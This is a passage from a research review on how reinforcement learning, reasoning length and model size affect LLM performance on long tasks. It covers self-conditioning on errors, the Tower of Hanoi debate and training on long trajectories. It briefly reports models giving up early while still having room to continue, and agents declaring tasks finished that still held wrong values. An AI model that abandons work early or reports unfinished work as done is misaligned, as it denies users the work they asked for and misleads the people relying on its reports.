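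This work also qualifies Amodei's claim that RL scores rise in a straight line with the logarithm of training time. The middle of Khatri and colleagues' curve looks like such a line, but the curve flattens near the ceiling. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) derives conditions under which either shape is a good local approximation. In its tests, the fitted curves predicted later performance better for some training problems and test subjects than for others, so a forecast for mathematics may be a poor guide to other subjects.

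### What the extra tokens are worth

Toby Ord argued in October 2025 that most of the gain from RL comes from letting models make good use of longer reasoning. He compared a base model with its reasoning version. At the same response length, RL gave a noticeable improvement, but the larger gain came from reasoning about 30 times as long.

Ord then compared two of OpenAI's charts for o1, its first reasoning model. Using 100 times as much compute to answer questions raised the AIME score from roughly 20% to 80%, while using 100 times as much for RL raised it only from about 33% to 66%. He estimated that RL would need about 10,000 times as much compute to raise the score from 20% to 80%. OpenAI had left the numbers off the compute axes, so he had to infer the scale. The two sources of improvement are also hard to separate, because a base model without RL can't make good use of the extra tokens.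 But if Ord is right, longer reasoning is a large part of what RL achieves, and only a small part of the added length can be waste.

Longer reasoning doesn't always help. Nohara, Nakamura and Yokota (2026), in *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models*, trained three models of up to 4 billion parameters with length penalties of different strengths. In many cases, accuracy rose with average response length up to a point, then levelled off or fell. Qwen3-4B-Base scored 24.7% on AIME with responses of about 6,600 tokens, but only 19.5% when it was trained without a length penalty and its responses exceeded 12,000 tokens.

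The best version penalised long reasoning more on problems the model usually solved and less on those it usually failed, where long reasoning is most likely to be useful. But with Qwen3-1.7B, the version without a penalty did as well as the best penalised one or slightly better, so the best length depends on the model.

Nohara and colleagues also found that accuracy fell because longer reasoning scattered the individual attempts more widely. When they sampled many answers to each problem, the most common answer kept getting more accurate with length, even where single attempts got less accurate. If four out of ten attempts give the right answer and the other six give six different wrong ones, the most common answer is right but a single attempt succeeds only 40% of the time. R1-Zero had a similar gap on AIME, with 77.9% for single attempts and 86.7% for the most common answer. Someone who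 can make several attempts may therefore prefer longer reasoning than someone who makes only one.

### Which parts nobody planned

Part of the growth in R1-Zero's response length was unplanned and arose because longer reasoning earned more reward. Dr. GRPO gives this interpretation some independent support, since responses still grew longer after Liu and colleagues removed the known bias.

It is less clear that RL created new ways of reasoning. *DAPO* reports that reflection was almost absent early in training and appeared later. But Cheng and colleagues sampled 16 responses per problem from Qwen3-14B-Base and 16 from its RL-trained version, and found that the average number of different approaches per problem fell from 3.24 to 2.66. About 12.7% of the trained model's responses used an approach that did not appear in the base model's 16. Many of those approaches may not have been new, because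 an approach that the base model uses 5% of the time would be absent from 44% of 16-response samples.

Khatri and colleagues estimate that R1-Zero's RL used 3.75% as much compute as its pretraining. This small share also suggests that RL built on abilities the base model already had, which favours the latent-ability view of long reasoning, with a large contribution from pretraining at scale.

Developers made this tendency a dependable method mostly by tuning the length limits, clipping and penalties, and often the reasoning habits of the starting model. Without that work, outputs could stay the same length, fill with repetition or grow until the model no longer reached an answer.

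## Why models fail as tasks get longer

Models that reason at length still fail once a task is long enough. If these failures are only small errors adding up, a larger model with a lower error rate should handle longer tasks, but size may not help if they have another cause.

In the best-known study of the question, *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple (2025) tested reasoning models on four puzzles whose length they could control. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. A puzzle with n disks takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so five disks need 31 moves and ten need 1,023.

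Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o3-mini solved the small puzzles, but their accuracy fell almost to zero beyond a certain size. Versions without thinking tokens failed at smaller sizes. As the puzzles approached the size where accuracy collapsed, the reasoning models also began to use fewer thinking tokens, although they were far below their output limits. Including the solution method in the prompt didn't help. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that current methods may be running into a fundamental barrier to general reasoning.

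A sudden collapse can come from errors compounding at a constant rate. In Tower of Hanoi, each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves, which roughly squares the success rate if the error rate per move stays constant. A model that solves seven disks 90% of the time would solve eight 81% of the time, ten 43% and twelve 3%. Plotted against the number of disks, this looks like a collapse, even though each move is as reliable as before.

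Other results are harder to explain by a constant error rate. Claude 3.7 Sonnet made more than 100 correct moves with ten disks but went wrong before move 50 with twelve. If the rate were constant, the first mistake should come at about the same point in both. In River Crossing, where pairs of people must share a small boat, the model produced only about four valid moves. Shojaee and colleagues suggested that larger versions of this puzzle are rare on the web, so the model may not have seen many in training.

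### Replies to the Apple study

*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), most of which Claude Opus wrote, was the sharpest reply. It showed that River Crossing has no solution with six or more pairs and a three-person boat, yet Shojaee and colleagues had counted these cases as failures. This was a plain mistake in the test, but it doesn't explain why models also failed with three pairs.

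Lawsen also argued that models cut long answers short on purpose. In one replication, a model wrote that it would stop "to avoid making this too long". When Lawsen asked for a program that solves the puzzle with 15 disks, several models wrote a correct one in under 5,000 tokens. Lawsen ran only a few trials. Because a program leaves the 32,767 moves to a computer, the result shows that the models could write out the method but not that they could carry it out themselves.

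Output limits can't be the direct cause of most of the failures. At about 10 tokens per move, a limit of 64,000 tokens has room for a 12-disk solution, and Lawsen conceded that most models failed before nine disks. The two main remaining explanations for the Hanoi results are that models make mistakes while carrying out a plan they know, or that they stop when they still have room to continue. Later experiments tested both.

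### Carrying out a known plan

Sinha and colleagues test the first explanation with a task in which a model keeps a running total. They give the model a table that assigns each of 100 words a number from −99 to 99, and each turn they name the next word whose number it should add. The model therefore needs no other knowledge and doesn't have to plan.

Suppose the first three words are "adult" (84), "doubt" (−64) and "alone" (46). The correct totals are 84, 20 and 66. If a model answers 84, 30 and 76, it has failed the task, even though only its second step is wrong. The third step is right because the model added 46 correctly to the total it had.

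Sinha and colleagues gave this task to Qwen3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters and to Gemma 3, Google's open models, with 4 to 27 billion. The models had to answer without thinking tokens. All except the two smallest got the first step right almost every time, yet the larger ones stayed accurate for many more turns. This is good evidence that scale improves long-horizon ability, because the task requires no knowledge or planning that a small model might lack.

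Even so, the best model, Qwen3-32B, fell below 50% success within 15 turns. The models became less reliable as the task went on. Qwen3-32B's accuracy per step started near 100% but must have averaged no more than about 95% over those turns. At a constant 99%, it would have lasted 69 turns.

Models were almost perfect at looking up numbers and at adding two given numbers when each was the only task. When they had to keep a running total of numbers supplied directly, their accuracy declined slowly. It fell much faster when they also had to look up the numbers.

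*The Deterministic Horizon* describes this kind of decline with a simple formula. In *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026), the error rate at step d is

$$\epsilon(d) = \epsilon_0 + \gamma\,\frac{d}{L}$$

where ε₀ is the starting error rate, L is the number of steps over which the model can still make good use of its earlier results, and γ sets how fast errors increase. If a single error ruins the task, the chance of completing d steps is then roughly

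$$P(d) \approx \exp\left(-\epsilon_0 d - \frac{\gamma d^2}{2L}\right)$$

The first term in the exponent is ordinary compounding. The second grows with the square of the length, so it matters more as tasks get longer. The paper found only a modest effect over the 60 steps it measured.

### When errors lead to more errors

Accuracy could decline because the context gets longer or because it fills up with the model's own mistakes. To separate the two, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the conversation history so that a chosen share of the model's earlier answers was wrong, then measured the model's accuracy at turn 100. Any loss of accuracy when every earlier answer is correct must come from the length of the context, and any further loss at higher error rates must come from the mistakes.

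They found both effects. With a fully correct history, smaller models were less accurate at turn 100 than at the start, and larger models lost less accuracy. Models with more than 200 billion parameters, such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, were nearly perfect, so scale largely removed the decline due to long context, at least for 100 turns.

Scale did not remove the other effect, which Sinha and colleagues call self-conditioning. Every model run without thinking, including the very large ones, became less accurate as the share of errors in its history rose. Larger models were, if anything, more affected. This is likely because pretraining teaches models to continue the patterns in a text, including a pattern of wrong answers, and larger models are better at picking up patterns.

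### What thinking changes

Qwen3 models with thinking switched on didn't show self-conditioning. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same even when every earlier answer in the history was wrong.

Sinha and colleagues offer two explanations. RL may train a model to get the task right instead of producing the most likely continuation. Or the cause may be that the software removes earlier turns' thinking tokens from the context, so the model approaches each turn afresh. When they read the reasoning, they found that the models didn't refer to their earlier answers. The models may have been recalculating the total from the list of words, in which case old errors couldn't affect the new total.

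Sinha and colleagues prompted Gemma 3 to reason step by step, and it still became less accurate as errors accumulated. This could be because it lacked the RL training that Qwen3 had, or because its earlier reasoning was still in the context. They had left that reasoning in because the model stopped reasoning without it. Asking models to check their previous total didn't solve the problem either. The checks used up the context window, and the models made new mistakes while checking.

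Thinking also lets a model do far more in one turn. Without it, even DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, which has about a trillion parameters, could not reliably add more than six numbers at once. DeepSeek-R1, a thinking model trained from the same base model as V3, could reliably add more than 100. The table gives results for the leading models of 2025, at a success rate of 80%.

| Model | Additions completed in one turn |
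|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 432 |
| Grok 4 | 384 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 |

These models are now more than a year old, so the figures are weak evidence of the current limit. But the gap between V3 and R1, two models of the same size, was much larger than any gap that size produced among models without thinking. With thinking on and ten words per turn, larger Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models still lasted longer than smaller ones.

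The adding task may overstate models' ability, because a network could in theory add a whole list of numbers in parallel. Sinha and colleagues therefore repeated the test with chains of matrix multiplications, which are thought to require more sequential work. Models couldn't multiply even two matrices without step-by-step reasoning, but they managed many more with it.

### Self-conditioning in realistic tasks

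An agent's history contains far more than running totals, so the effect might be weaker in ordinary work. Sinha and colleagues read failed attempts from three agent tests and looked for cases where the agent kept repeating an earlier mistake. They estimated that this happened in about 48% of failures in ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores, 33% in WebShop, a simulated online shop, and 20% in GAIA, a set of research questions. They made these rough judgements by hand. An agent might also repeat a mistake because it can't find another approach.

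Wang, An and colleagues (2026), in *The Cost of Failure*, ran a controlled experiment on ALFWorld. In ordinary runs, Qwen3-8B succeeded 40% of the time when its history contained no failed actions and 7% when failed actions and error messages made up at least two fifths of it. But agents make more errors on hard tasks and are also less likely to complete them. To separate the effect of errors from that of difficulty, the researchers stopped the agent partway through a task and inserted failed actions that changed nothing in the simulated house. In other copies of the same situation, they inserted neutral text of the same length.

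| Turns inserted | Change in success with failed actions | Change with neutral text |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −4.3 to −4.7 points | −0.9 to −2.3 points |
| 2 | −5.7 to −6.0 points | −3.0 to −3.8 points |
| 3 | −8.2 to −8.8 points | −5.6 to −5.9 points |

Failed actions did more harm than neutral text in every comparison, by 1.9 to 3.8 points, so self-conditioning also occurs outside the adding task. But the effect was fairly small here, and with three inserted turns, about two thirds of the harm came from the extra length alone. Task difficulty probably explains most of the gap between 40% and 7%.

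Newer models show a similar gap in ordinary runs. GPT-5.1 completed 81% of ALFWorld tasks when it made no invalid moves and 33% when it made at least one. Wang and colleagues didn't repeat the insertion experiment on GPT-5.1, so we can't tell how much of that gap the invalid moves caused. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), an empirical study of where errors enter agents' runs, points out the same weakness in most of the earlier evidence that one error makes the next more likely.

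Wang and colleagues also tried to reduce the problem through training. Ordinary RL rewards only the final result, so they added a second advantage that compares attempts by the share of their actions that were valid:

$$\hat{A} = (1-\lambda)\,A_{\text{success}} + \lambda\,A_{\text{valid}}$$

Here λ sets how much weight validity gets. The second term still provides a signal when every attempt in a group fails, whereas ordinary GRPO provides none. On ALFWorld, adding this term raised Qwen3-8B's success rate from 31.2% under ordinary RL to 41.2% and cut the share of the history taken up by failures from 8.7% to 2.8%. The model's size did not change, so changing the reward was enough to keep many errors out of the context.

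Some errors may be useful to have in the history. In *When to Intervene?* (2026), agents that had already recovered from one error recovered from 76% of later errors of the same type, but only 47.5% of errors of a different type. A record of how the agent fixed a problem may help it fix similar ones. However, the researchers only observed the agents and did not insert errors, so errors of the same type may also have been easier to fix.

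### Wrong results carried forward

An early error can ruin a long task even if it causes no others. In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, Serval (2026) had Qwen3-8B, without thinking, process 400 records and number each one. The model made no counting errors in 8,000 steps. Serval then raised the number in one of the model's answers by 10. In all 20 runs, the model kept counting from the wrong number and never corrected it. Under Sinha and colleagues' definition, each of these later steps would be correct.

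Reminding the model of the true count before every message fixed the problem within two steps in all 20 runs. But when Serval inserted a block of irrelevant text before each record, the count went wrong in every run, although the model processed the individual records about as well as before. Larger models made fewer errors on another part of the task, recognising records they had already seen.

Recent models often carry errors forward in realistic work. *LongDS-Bench* (2026) tests agents on long data analyses in which later questions build on earlier results. Between 52% and 69% of the wrong answers came from problems specific to long tasks, with GPT-5.4 at the lower end. In the largest group, the current step was right but relied on a wrong earlier result.

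Deleting errors from the history worked in the adding task, where the history contains the only record of the total. Real agents also change files, bookings and databases, and deleting an error from the history doesn't undo the changes it caused.

*Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error* (Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 on tasks that involved filling in a plan, such as a week of meals and venues. The two models continued from 319 situations in which an earlier agent had entered a wrong value.

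When a note pointed out the error and gave the right value, the models got 66% of the next few entries right, compared with 51% when the note contained nothing useful. The researchers also rewrote the history so that the earlier agent appeared to have entered the right value, but left the wrong one in the plan. The models then got 44% right, against 50% when the history was left alone. The models could see the right value in both the note and the rewritten history, but the rewritten history gave them no reason to correct the plan.

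This result shows that leading models from 2026 still depend on an accurate record of what has gone wrong, though it doesn't test self-conditioning, because the two models were continuing another model's work. The agent itself often doesn't provide such a record. In the runs from which Pakhomov and colleagues took their examples, agents declared 1,074 tasks finished, but 393 of those still contained a wrong value that the agent had entered and the software had accepted.

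### Stopping too soon

The other explanation for the Hanoi results was that models stop while they still have room to continue. Engineers at Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, called this behaviour "context anxiety" when they saw it in Claude Sonnet 4.5. The term describes what models do and write, and doesn't imply that they feel anything.

*Lost in Context*, a study from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, tested models on Tower of Hanoi puzzles with 2 to 12 disks. The researchers used a judge model to look for passages in which the tested model reasoned that the full answer would be too long to write. They counted a failure as "anxiety-driven" if the tested model gave up for this reason, and "capability-driven" if it attempted the puzzle and got it wrong.

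| Model | Failures due to giving up | Accuracy with eight disks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 73% | 41% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 66% | 29% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 42% | 34% |
| o4-mini | 20% | 61% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 11% | 55% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5% | 22% |

Giving up was the main cause of failure for two of the six models, both of which Shojaee and colleagues had tested. This supports part of Lawsen's argument. But a model that keeps going doesn't necessarily succeed. Gemini 2.5 Flash hardly ever gave up, yet it had the lowest accuracy. From Claude Sonnet 3.7 to 4.5, the share of failures due to giving up fell from 73% to 11%, while average accuracy over all sizes rose only from 68% to 72%.

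Success rates alone would have hidden all this. Claude Sonnet 3.7 solved 74% of puzzles with seven disks. A constant error rate per move would then predict 55% with eight disks and 9% with ten, and the measured figures were 41% and 8%. The pattern looks much like compounding error, yet in most of the failures the model had given up. (The accuracy figures are approximate, since some of them are impossible with the 30 puzzles per size that the study describes.)

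Some of the giving up was reasonable. The study estimates that Claude models need about 25 tokens per move, so a 12-disk solution takes about 102,000 tokens, which exceeds their limit of 64,000. These puzzles made up about a third of Claude Sonnet 3.7's failures. Even if it gave up on all of them, giving up would still account for more than half of its failures on puzzles whose solutions fit within the limit.

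The researchers blame poor estimates of length. After each answer, they asked the model how many tokens it had used. Its estimates were on average about 24% too high when its reasoning had shown context anxiety, and about 19% too low otherwise. Because the question came after the answer, the overestimates may not have caused the model to stop. The judge model was also unreliable. It wrongly flagged 21% of the examples that human readers considered clean and missed 20% of the others.

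The best evidence that this behaviour can change comes from fine-tuning. The researchers took correct solutions to puzzles with an even number of disks and removed any whose reasoning contained complaints about length. They trained GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, on the reasoning in the remaining solutions, then tested it on puzzles with an odd number of disks.

| Test | Context anxiety before → after | Accuracy before → after | Accuracy after training on all correct solutions |
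|---|---|---|---|
| 3 disks | 5% → 2% | 97% → 97% | 93% |
| 5 disks | 28% → 12% | 77% → 83% | 47% |
| 7 disks | 63% → 34% | 3% → 7% | 0% |

The behaviour fell by more than half with three and five disks and by slightly less than half with seven. Accuracy changed much less. Out of 30 puzzles per size, the model solved two more with five disks and one more with seven. The last column is stronger evidence, because leaving the complaints in the training data made the model much worse at five disks. A model can evidently learn to give up from the examples it imitates, as it can learn to write short answers. But fixing this removes only one cause of failure, and a 127-move solution was still too hard for this model.

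### More steps without better results

In all these tasks, the model knows what to do, but *UltraHorizon* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested agents that had to find out. In one of its three environments, an agent moves around a grid to discover how five letters affect its score and energy. In another, it works out the rules behind changing letter sequences, and in the third, the genetics of an invented species.

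Luo and colleagues gave GLM-4.5, a Chinese open model, budgets of 25 to 150 steps and ran it 32 times at each. On the grid task, its score rose to 7.3 out of 100 at 125 steps and then fell to 6.6, a difference of about one discovered rule across 32 runs, which could easily be chance. In genetics, it did best with 25 steps, the smallest budget. On letter sequences, it never scored much above 4. The safer conclusion is that several times as many steps brought little benefit. Luo and colleagues call this a failure of "simple scaling", but they mean scaling the number of steps and didn't test model size.

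They also argue that length itself is the main obstacle, because the share of hidden rules GLM-4.5 discovered on the grid fell from 34% with one rule to 14% with two and 6% with five. But the agent discovered about 0.34 rules per run when there was one and about 0.28 when there were two, three, four or five. The percentage therefore fell mostly because there were more rules to discover, while the number discovered barely changed. This could happen if the agent settled for its first finding, or if one kind of rule was much easier to discover than the rest.

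Luo and colleagues favour the first explanation, which they call "in-context locking", where agents fix on an early idea and keep acting on it. They found that GLM-4.5's token choices became more predictable during a run. This is weak evidence, because an agent that was learning the rules would also become more certain. Their reading of the failed runs is more convincing, and so is how agents behaved when they could choose when to stop. DeepSeek-V3 made about 12 tool calls in the genetics task under that condition, instead of 71. Clearing the history and having the agent reread its own notes produced better results than a larger budget alone, which suggests that a crowded context was part of the problem.

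### Which failures size cures

| Failure | Effect of a larger model | Effect of training or other changes |
|---|---|---|
| Mistakes in single steps | Fewer mistakes, so longer runs | Thinking tokens help greatly |
| Decline due to long context | Largely cured for 100 turns of the adding task | Not isolated in these experiments |
| Self-conditioning | No improvement without thinking | Absent in Qwen3's thinking models; RL can reduce the errors that trigger it |
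| Wrong results carried forward | Not tested directly | Accurate reminders and notes about errors help |
| Giving up early | Not tested directly | Fine-tuning cuts it by about half |
| Settling on an early idea | Not tested directly | Refreshing the context from notes helps |

Long context and self-conditioning are the most clearly separated causes, because Sinha and colleagues distinguished them in one experiment on the same models. For the last three rows, none of these studies compared models that differed only in size, so a larger model might help there too.

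Size and training can also reinforce each other. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* describes a run as clean, contaminated by an error or beyond repair. Suppose an agent makes an error with probability e at each step. After an error, each further step either repairs the damage, with probability r, or makes it permanent, with probability d. The run then fails at a rate of roughly

$$e \times \frac{d}{d+r}$$

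per step. If e is 1% and both d and r are 5%, half of the errors become permanent, and the agent has an even chance of lasting about 140 steps. A larger model that halves e doubles this to about 280. Training that raises r from 5% to 15% has exactly the same effect, because only a quarter of the errors then become permanent. An agent with both improvements would last about 550 steps.

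## What training on long tasks adds, and whether it can replace size

The scale view and the strong engineering view differ on whether training on short tasks lengthens a model's horizon. Researchers can test this by training copies of one model on tasks of different lengths. They also have to vary the model's size to find out whether training on long tasks can replace size.

### From single problems to chains

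In *h1*, Motwani, Ivanova and colleagues (2025) ran the first test with school arithmetic. They linked GSM8K questions into chains in which each answer supplies a number for the next question. In one chain, a babysitter earns $10, and a wallet in the second question costs ten times that amount. The wallet's buyer needs another $5, so in the third question, a man writes a five-page letter to each of two friends twice a week, or 1,040 pages a year. The model earned a reward only if its final answer was right.

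One copy of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a chat model with 3 billion parameters, trained on single problems first, then on chains of two, and so on up to five. Three other copies got the same amount of compute, but one trained only on single problems, one only on chains of five, and one on a random mixture of lengths. The table gives the percentage of correct final answers.

| Training | 1 problem | 2 problems | 3 problems | 5 problems |
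|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.8 | 35.1 | 20.1 | 3.6 |
| Single problems only | 86.8 | 37.1 | 21.4 | 3.9 |
| Chains of five only | 82.7 | 43.4 | 20.4 | 1.5 |
| Random mixture | 82.8 | 12.7 | 2.0 | 0.0 |
| Curriculum | 86.0 | 58.5 | 36.4 | 9.8 |

Training on single problems made the model better at them but barely helped it with chains of problems. The curriculum nearly tripled accuracy on chains of five, though the model still failed nine out of ten of those chains.

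Errors on single problems can't account for the low starting scores. At 82.8% accuracy per problem, the compounding formula predicts that the model would finish a chain of five 39% of the time, but it managed only 3.6%. Motwani and colleagues therefore add a second factor:

$$s_j = p\,\sigma_j\,s_{j-1}$$

Here s_j is the chance that the first j answers are all correct, p is the accuracy on single problems, and σ_j is the share of that accuracy that remains at position j. Calculated from the table, σ for the second problem was about 0.51 before training. Training on single problems raised p but left σ nearly unchanged at 0.49, while the curriculum raised it to 0.79. The model had apparently lacked a skill that single problems don't exercise, such as keeping track of earlier results and putting them in the right place.

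Much of that skill came from training on the shortest chains. Accuracy on chains of five was 2.1% after the first stage, 6.3% after the model had practised chains of two, and 9.8% at the end. In this experiment, training on short tasks carried over to longer ones if the short tasks included at least one step that depended on another.

The random mixture is harder to explain, because the model's accuracy on chains of two fell from 35% to 13%. If the long chains had only given no signal, accuracy would have stayed at 35%. Something in that run made the model worse, so the run is weak evidence that the order of training matters.

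Motwani and colleagues also calculate that training directly on long chains needs a batch of attempts that grows exponentially with length, because a model rarely completes a long chain at first. With a curriculum, the batch has to grow only in proportion to length, provided the model has already mastered the earlier problems and doesn't forget them. More compute can partly make up for a shortage of long examples. When trained on more short chains and fewer long ones, the model reached about the same accuracy but needed more training tokens.

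Some of the benefit carried over to other kinds of tasks. Curriculum training raised the score on the 2024 AIME from 5.1% to 10.5%, compared with 6.9% for single-problem training, though the gain from 5.1% to 10.5% is fewer than two of the 30 problems. On a test of propositional logic, it raised the score from 22.9% to 47.1%, while single-problem training lowered it to 12.4%. On chains of six to eight problems, longer than any in training, the curriculum model stayed ahead of the original even when each model had 128 attempts. Yue and colleagues had used this kind of many-attempt comparison to argue that RL adds no new ability.

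### Long trajectories as training data

Researchers have no supply of ready-made chains for ordinary work, so they build them. *daVinci-Agency* (2026) starts from pull requests, the changes to a program that developers submit for review. A later request often repairs or extends an earlier one. The researchers linked as many as five requests that referred to each other and had the open model GLM-4.6 carry them out in order, building on its own earlier code, including any mistakes. They kept only attempts that came close to what the human developers had done. This left 239 trajectories, averaging 85,000 tokens and 116 tool calls each.

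Fine-tuning GLM-4.6 on these 239 examples raised its average over six tests from 44.1% to 47.5%. Its score on Toolathlon, a test of long tasks with many tools, rose from 15.7% to 23.1%. In comparison runs, training on 600 chains linked only by date lowered the average to 42.5%, and training on 2,786 single requests lowered it to 31.5%.

These comparisons seem to show that dependencies between steps matter more than the amount of data. But GLM-4.6's score on SWE-bench, where agents repair individual faults in real programs, fell from 60.8% to 16.6% after training on single requests. Short examples shouldn't do so much harm on a test of single repairs, so that dataset probably had other problems. A better comparison took trajectories that averaged 59,000 tokens and extended them to 85,000 by completing more requests in the same chains. Training on the longer versions improved scores by up to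 8% in relative terms, but they also contained 43% more text, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of length from that of quantity.

Long tasks generated by AI often contain shortcuts. For example, the files may already include the function the agent is supposed to write, leaving it only one constant to change. In *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence*, Zou, Ma and colleagues (2026) had a separate agent attempt each new task, checked which parts of the work it could skip, and rebuilt the task to require them. They then added requirements that depended on earlier results. DeepSeek-V4-Pro worked through the 1,535 tasks and produced 2,852 usable trajectories, which averaged 53 turns. Its averages on nine other open task collections ranged from 4 to 16 turns.

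After fine-tuning on these trajectories, Qwen3.5-27B rose from 41.6% to 55.8% on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of tasks that agents carry out on a command line. Other groups had trained the same base model on mostly shorter trajectories, reaching 52.8% with 32,000 of them and 49.4% with 327,200. Training on fewer, longer examples worked better here, although the collections may also differ in task quality and in the models that solved the tasks. The fine-tuned model also improved on all five short reasoning tests, including a rise from 86.7% to 93.3% on the 2025 AIME. It probably picked up some general ability from DeepSeek-V4-Pro, so its gain on Terminal-Bench probably didn't come only from practice at long tasks.

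Training on more of each trajectory can make a model worse. Dang, Just and Jia (2026), in *Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training*, varied how many tokens of each trajectory they used. A model trained on up to 12,000 tokens solved 29 Terminal-Bench tasks, and one trained on up to 16,000 solved 26. Models trained on very short excerpts learned to stop too early, those trained on medium ones learned to recover from errors, and those trained on long ones learned to persist when they should have stopped. At 16,000 tokens, training first on the openings and then only on the continuations to which the model already assigned the highest probability raised the number of successful attempts from 110 to 126. With half of the long data, the number was 122.

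Qian, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AREX-2*, collected trajectories in which an agent spends hours improving one solution by submitting it, reading the score and revising. Failed attempts stay in the context, so the model learns to respond to errors. It doesn't learn to make those errors itself, because the training loss covers only the decisions that make progress.

Their main test was MLE-bench Lite, a set of 22 past machine learning contests from the website Kaggle. The score is the percentage of contests in which the agent would have won a medal.

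| Model | Advice in the context | Number of rounds | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | None | Standard | 28.8 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | General | Standard | 41.2 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | General and task-specific | Increased | 68.2 |
| AREX-2 | General and task-specific | Standard | 75.8 |
| AREX-2 | General and task-specific | Increased | 81.8 |

Written advice and extra rounds added 39.4 points without any training. Training added another 13.6 points under the same conditions, or about three contests. Qian and colleagues did not run AREX-2 without the advice, so the table doesn't show the effect of training alone. It does show that changes outside the model can raise scores more than training the model does, even in a study designed to demonstrate the value of training.

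AREX-2 also did well at web research, although the team had added no new training data for it. It scored 84.0% on BrowseComp, a set of questions about hard-to-find facts. An earlier model from the same group, with 122 billion parameters and trained on the same research data, scored more than 12 points lower with a similar number of turns. This suggests that practice at improving programs carries over to other work and can make up for a fourfold difference in size. However, AREX-2 also started from a newer base model, and the team gives no BrowseComp score for that model before this training.

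### Practice in long sessions

A model that imitates trajectories sees how another agent handled a long task. RL lets it practise, but someone has to decide how long each attempt may run. In *Elastic Horizon*, Zhang and colleagues let the agent's own successes set the limit. After each training step, the limit on actions, K, changes to

$$K_{t+1} = (1-\alpha)\,K_t + \alpha\,(P_{90} + \Delta)$$

where P₉₀ is the number of actions within which 90% of recent successful attempts finished, Δ is a small allowance for harder tasks, and α sets the speed of adjustment. Suppose the limit is 50, P₉₀ is 18, Δ is 4 and α is 0.1. The next limit is 47.2, and it keeps falling towards 22 unless the agent begins to succeed at longer tasks.

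In the experiments, the limit settled in about the same range whether it started at 10 or 50. This method gave the best success rates at both 7 and 14 billion parameters and used up to 25% fewer tokens per training step. Earlier schedules raised the limit steadily to a maximum that people chose in advance. With this method, attempts get longer because the model's ability grows, which fits the scale view more closely.

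People also use agents for one task after another in the same session, so old messages and files accumulate. In *No Reset* (2026), Froger, Bettini and colleagues, most of whom work at Meta, built such sessions from two existing tests. GAIA2 simulates a phone with email, contacts and a calendar, and SWE-Bench Pro consists of reported problems in real programs. An agent had to do up to 20 tasks in a row on GAIA2 and up to 40 on SWE-Bench Pro.

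Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 stayed within 2 points of the average scores they got when they started each task fresh. DeepSeek-V4-Pro lost 5.9 points, although it had done about as well as the other two on separate SWE-Bench Pro tasks. The averages also don't reflect some of the harm. GPT-5.4's average on SWE-Bench Pro fell by only 0.2 points, but the share of tasks it solved in all three runs fell by 7.6 points.

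All three models wrote fewer tokens per task, partly because they reused earlier work. In one session, an agent wrote a script that fetched contacts ten at a time and stopped at 130. Later tasks reused the script, even though the phone might hold more contacts. Runs that used scripts with a fixed limit succeeded 77.2% of the time, compared with 86.7% for runs whose scripts checked whether they had fetched everything. All three models did worse on SWE-Bench Pro with a context window of a million tokens than with one of 200,000.

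Froger and colleagues then trained Meta's Muse Glimmer-30B in two ways on the same GAIA2-style tasks. In ordinary RL, the model started each task with an empty context. In the new method, Seq-RL, the model first received about 100,000 tokens from one of its earlier sessions, in which it had succeeded at only about a quarter of the tasks. It then did six more tasks, and the reward for each task also depended on the results of the later ones.

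The average reward rose by 3% in ordinary RL and by 91% when the same tasks came after a long history. These are relative increases, and the model probably started lower with a cluttered context, so the second figure may exaggerate the difference. The test on SWE-Bench Pro is more convincing, because neither version had trained on programming. The Seq-RL model scored 6.0 points lower when it worked through tasks in sequence than when it started fresh, while the ordinary RL model scored 21.9 points lower. The Seq-RL model ran tests 2.7 times per task, and the ordinary one ran them about once.

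This is the clearest evidence that long practice adds something short practice doesn't, because both used the same tasks and model. It also fits the earlier finding that models go wrong when their own errors are in the context, because Seq-RL gives them practice in that situation.

### Size against recipe

In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents*, Wu, Sun and colleagues (2026) varied model size and training on one task, TravelPlanner. An agent plans a trip with six search tools and succeeds only if the plan meets every requirement, such as the budget and the traveller's preferences. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5 chat models of three sizes on 1,198 successful trajectories from DeepSeek-V3.2, averaging nine tool calls each. They then applied RL with 1,000 other requests and compared four rewards. The table gives the percentage of successful plans.

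| Training | 1.5 billion parameters | 3 billion | 7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| SFT | 6.9 | 12.2 | 19.7 |
| SFT and RL, reward only for success | 33.8 | 46.6 | 60.9 |
| SFT and RL, reward for fully met groups of requirements | 30.1 | 48.2 | 58.9 |
| SFT and RL, credit for every requirement | 33.1 | 47.0 | 62.8 |
| SFT and RL, detailed credit first, then success only | 34.9 | 49.9 | 57.0 |

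Without training for the task, size made no difference. After SFT, the largest model led the smallest by 12.8 points, and it led by 27.9 points with the best reward at each size. Size therefore seems to matter more when training is better.

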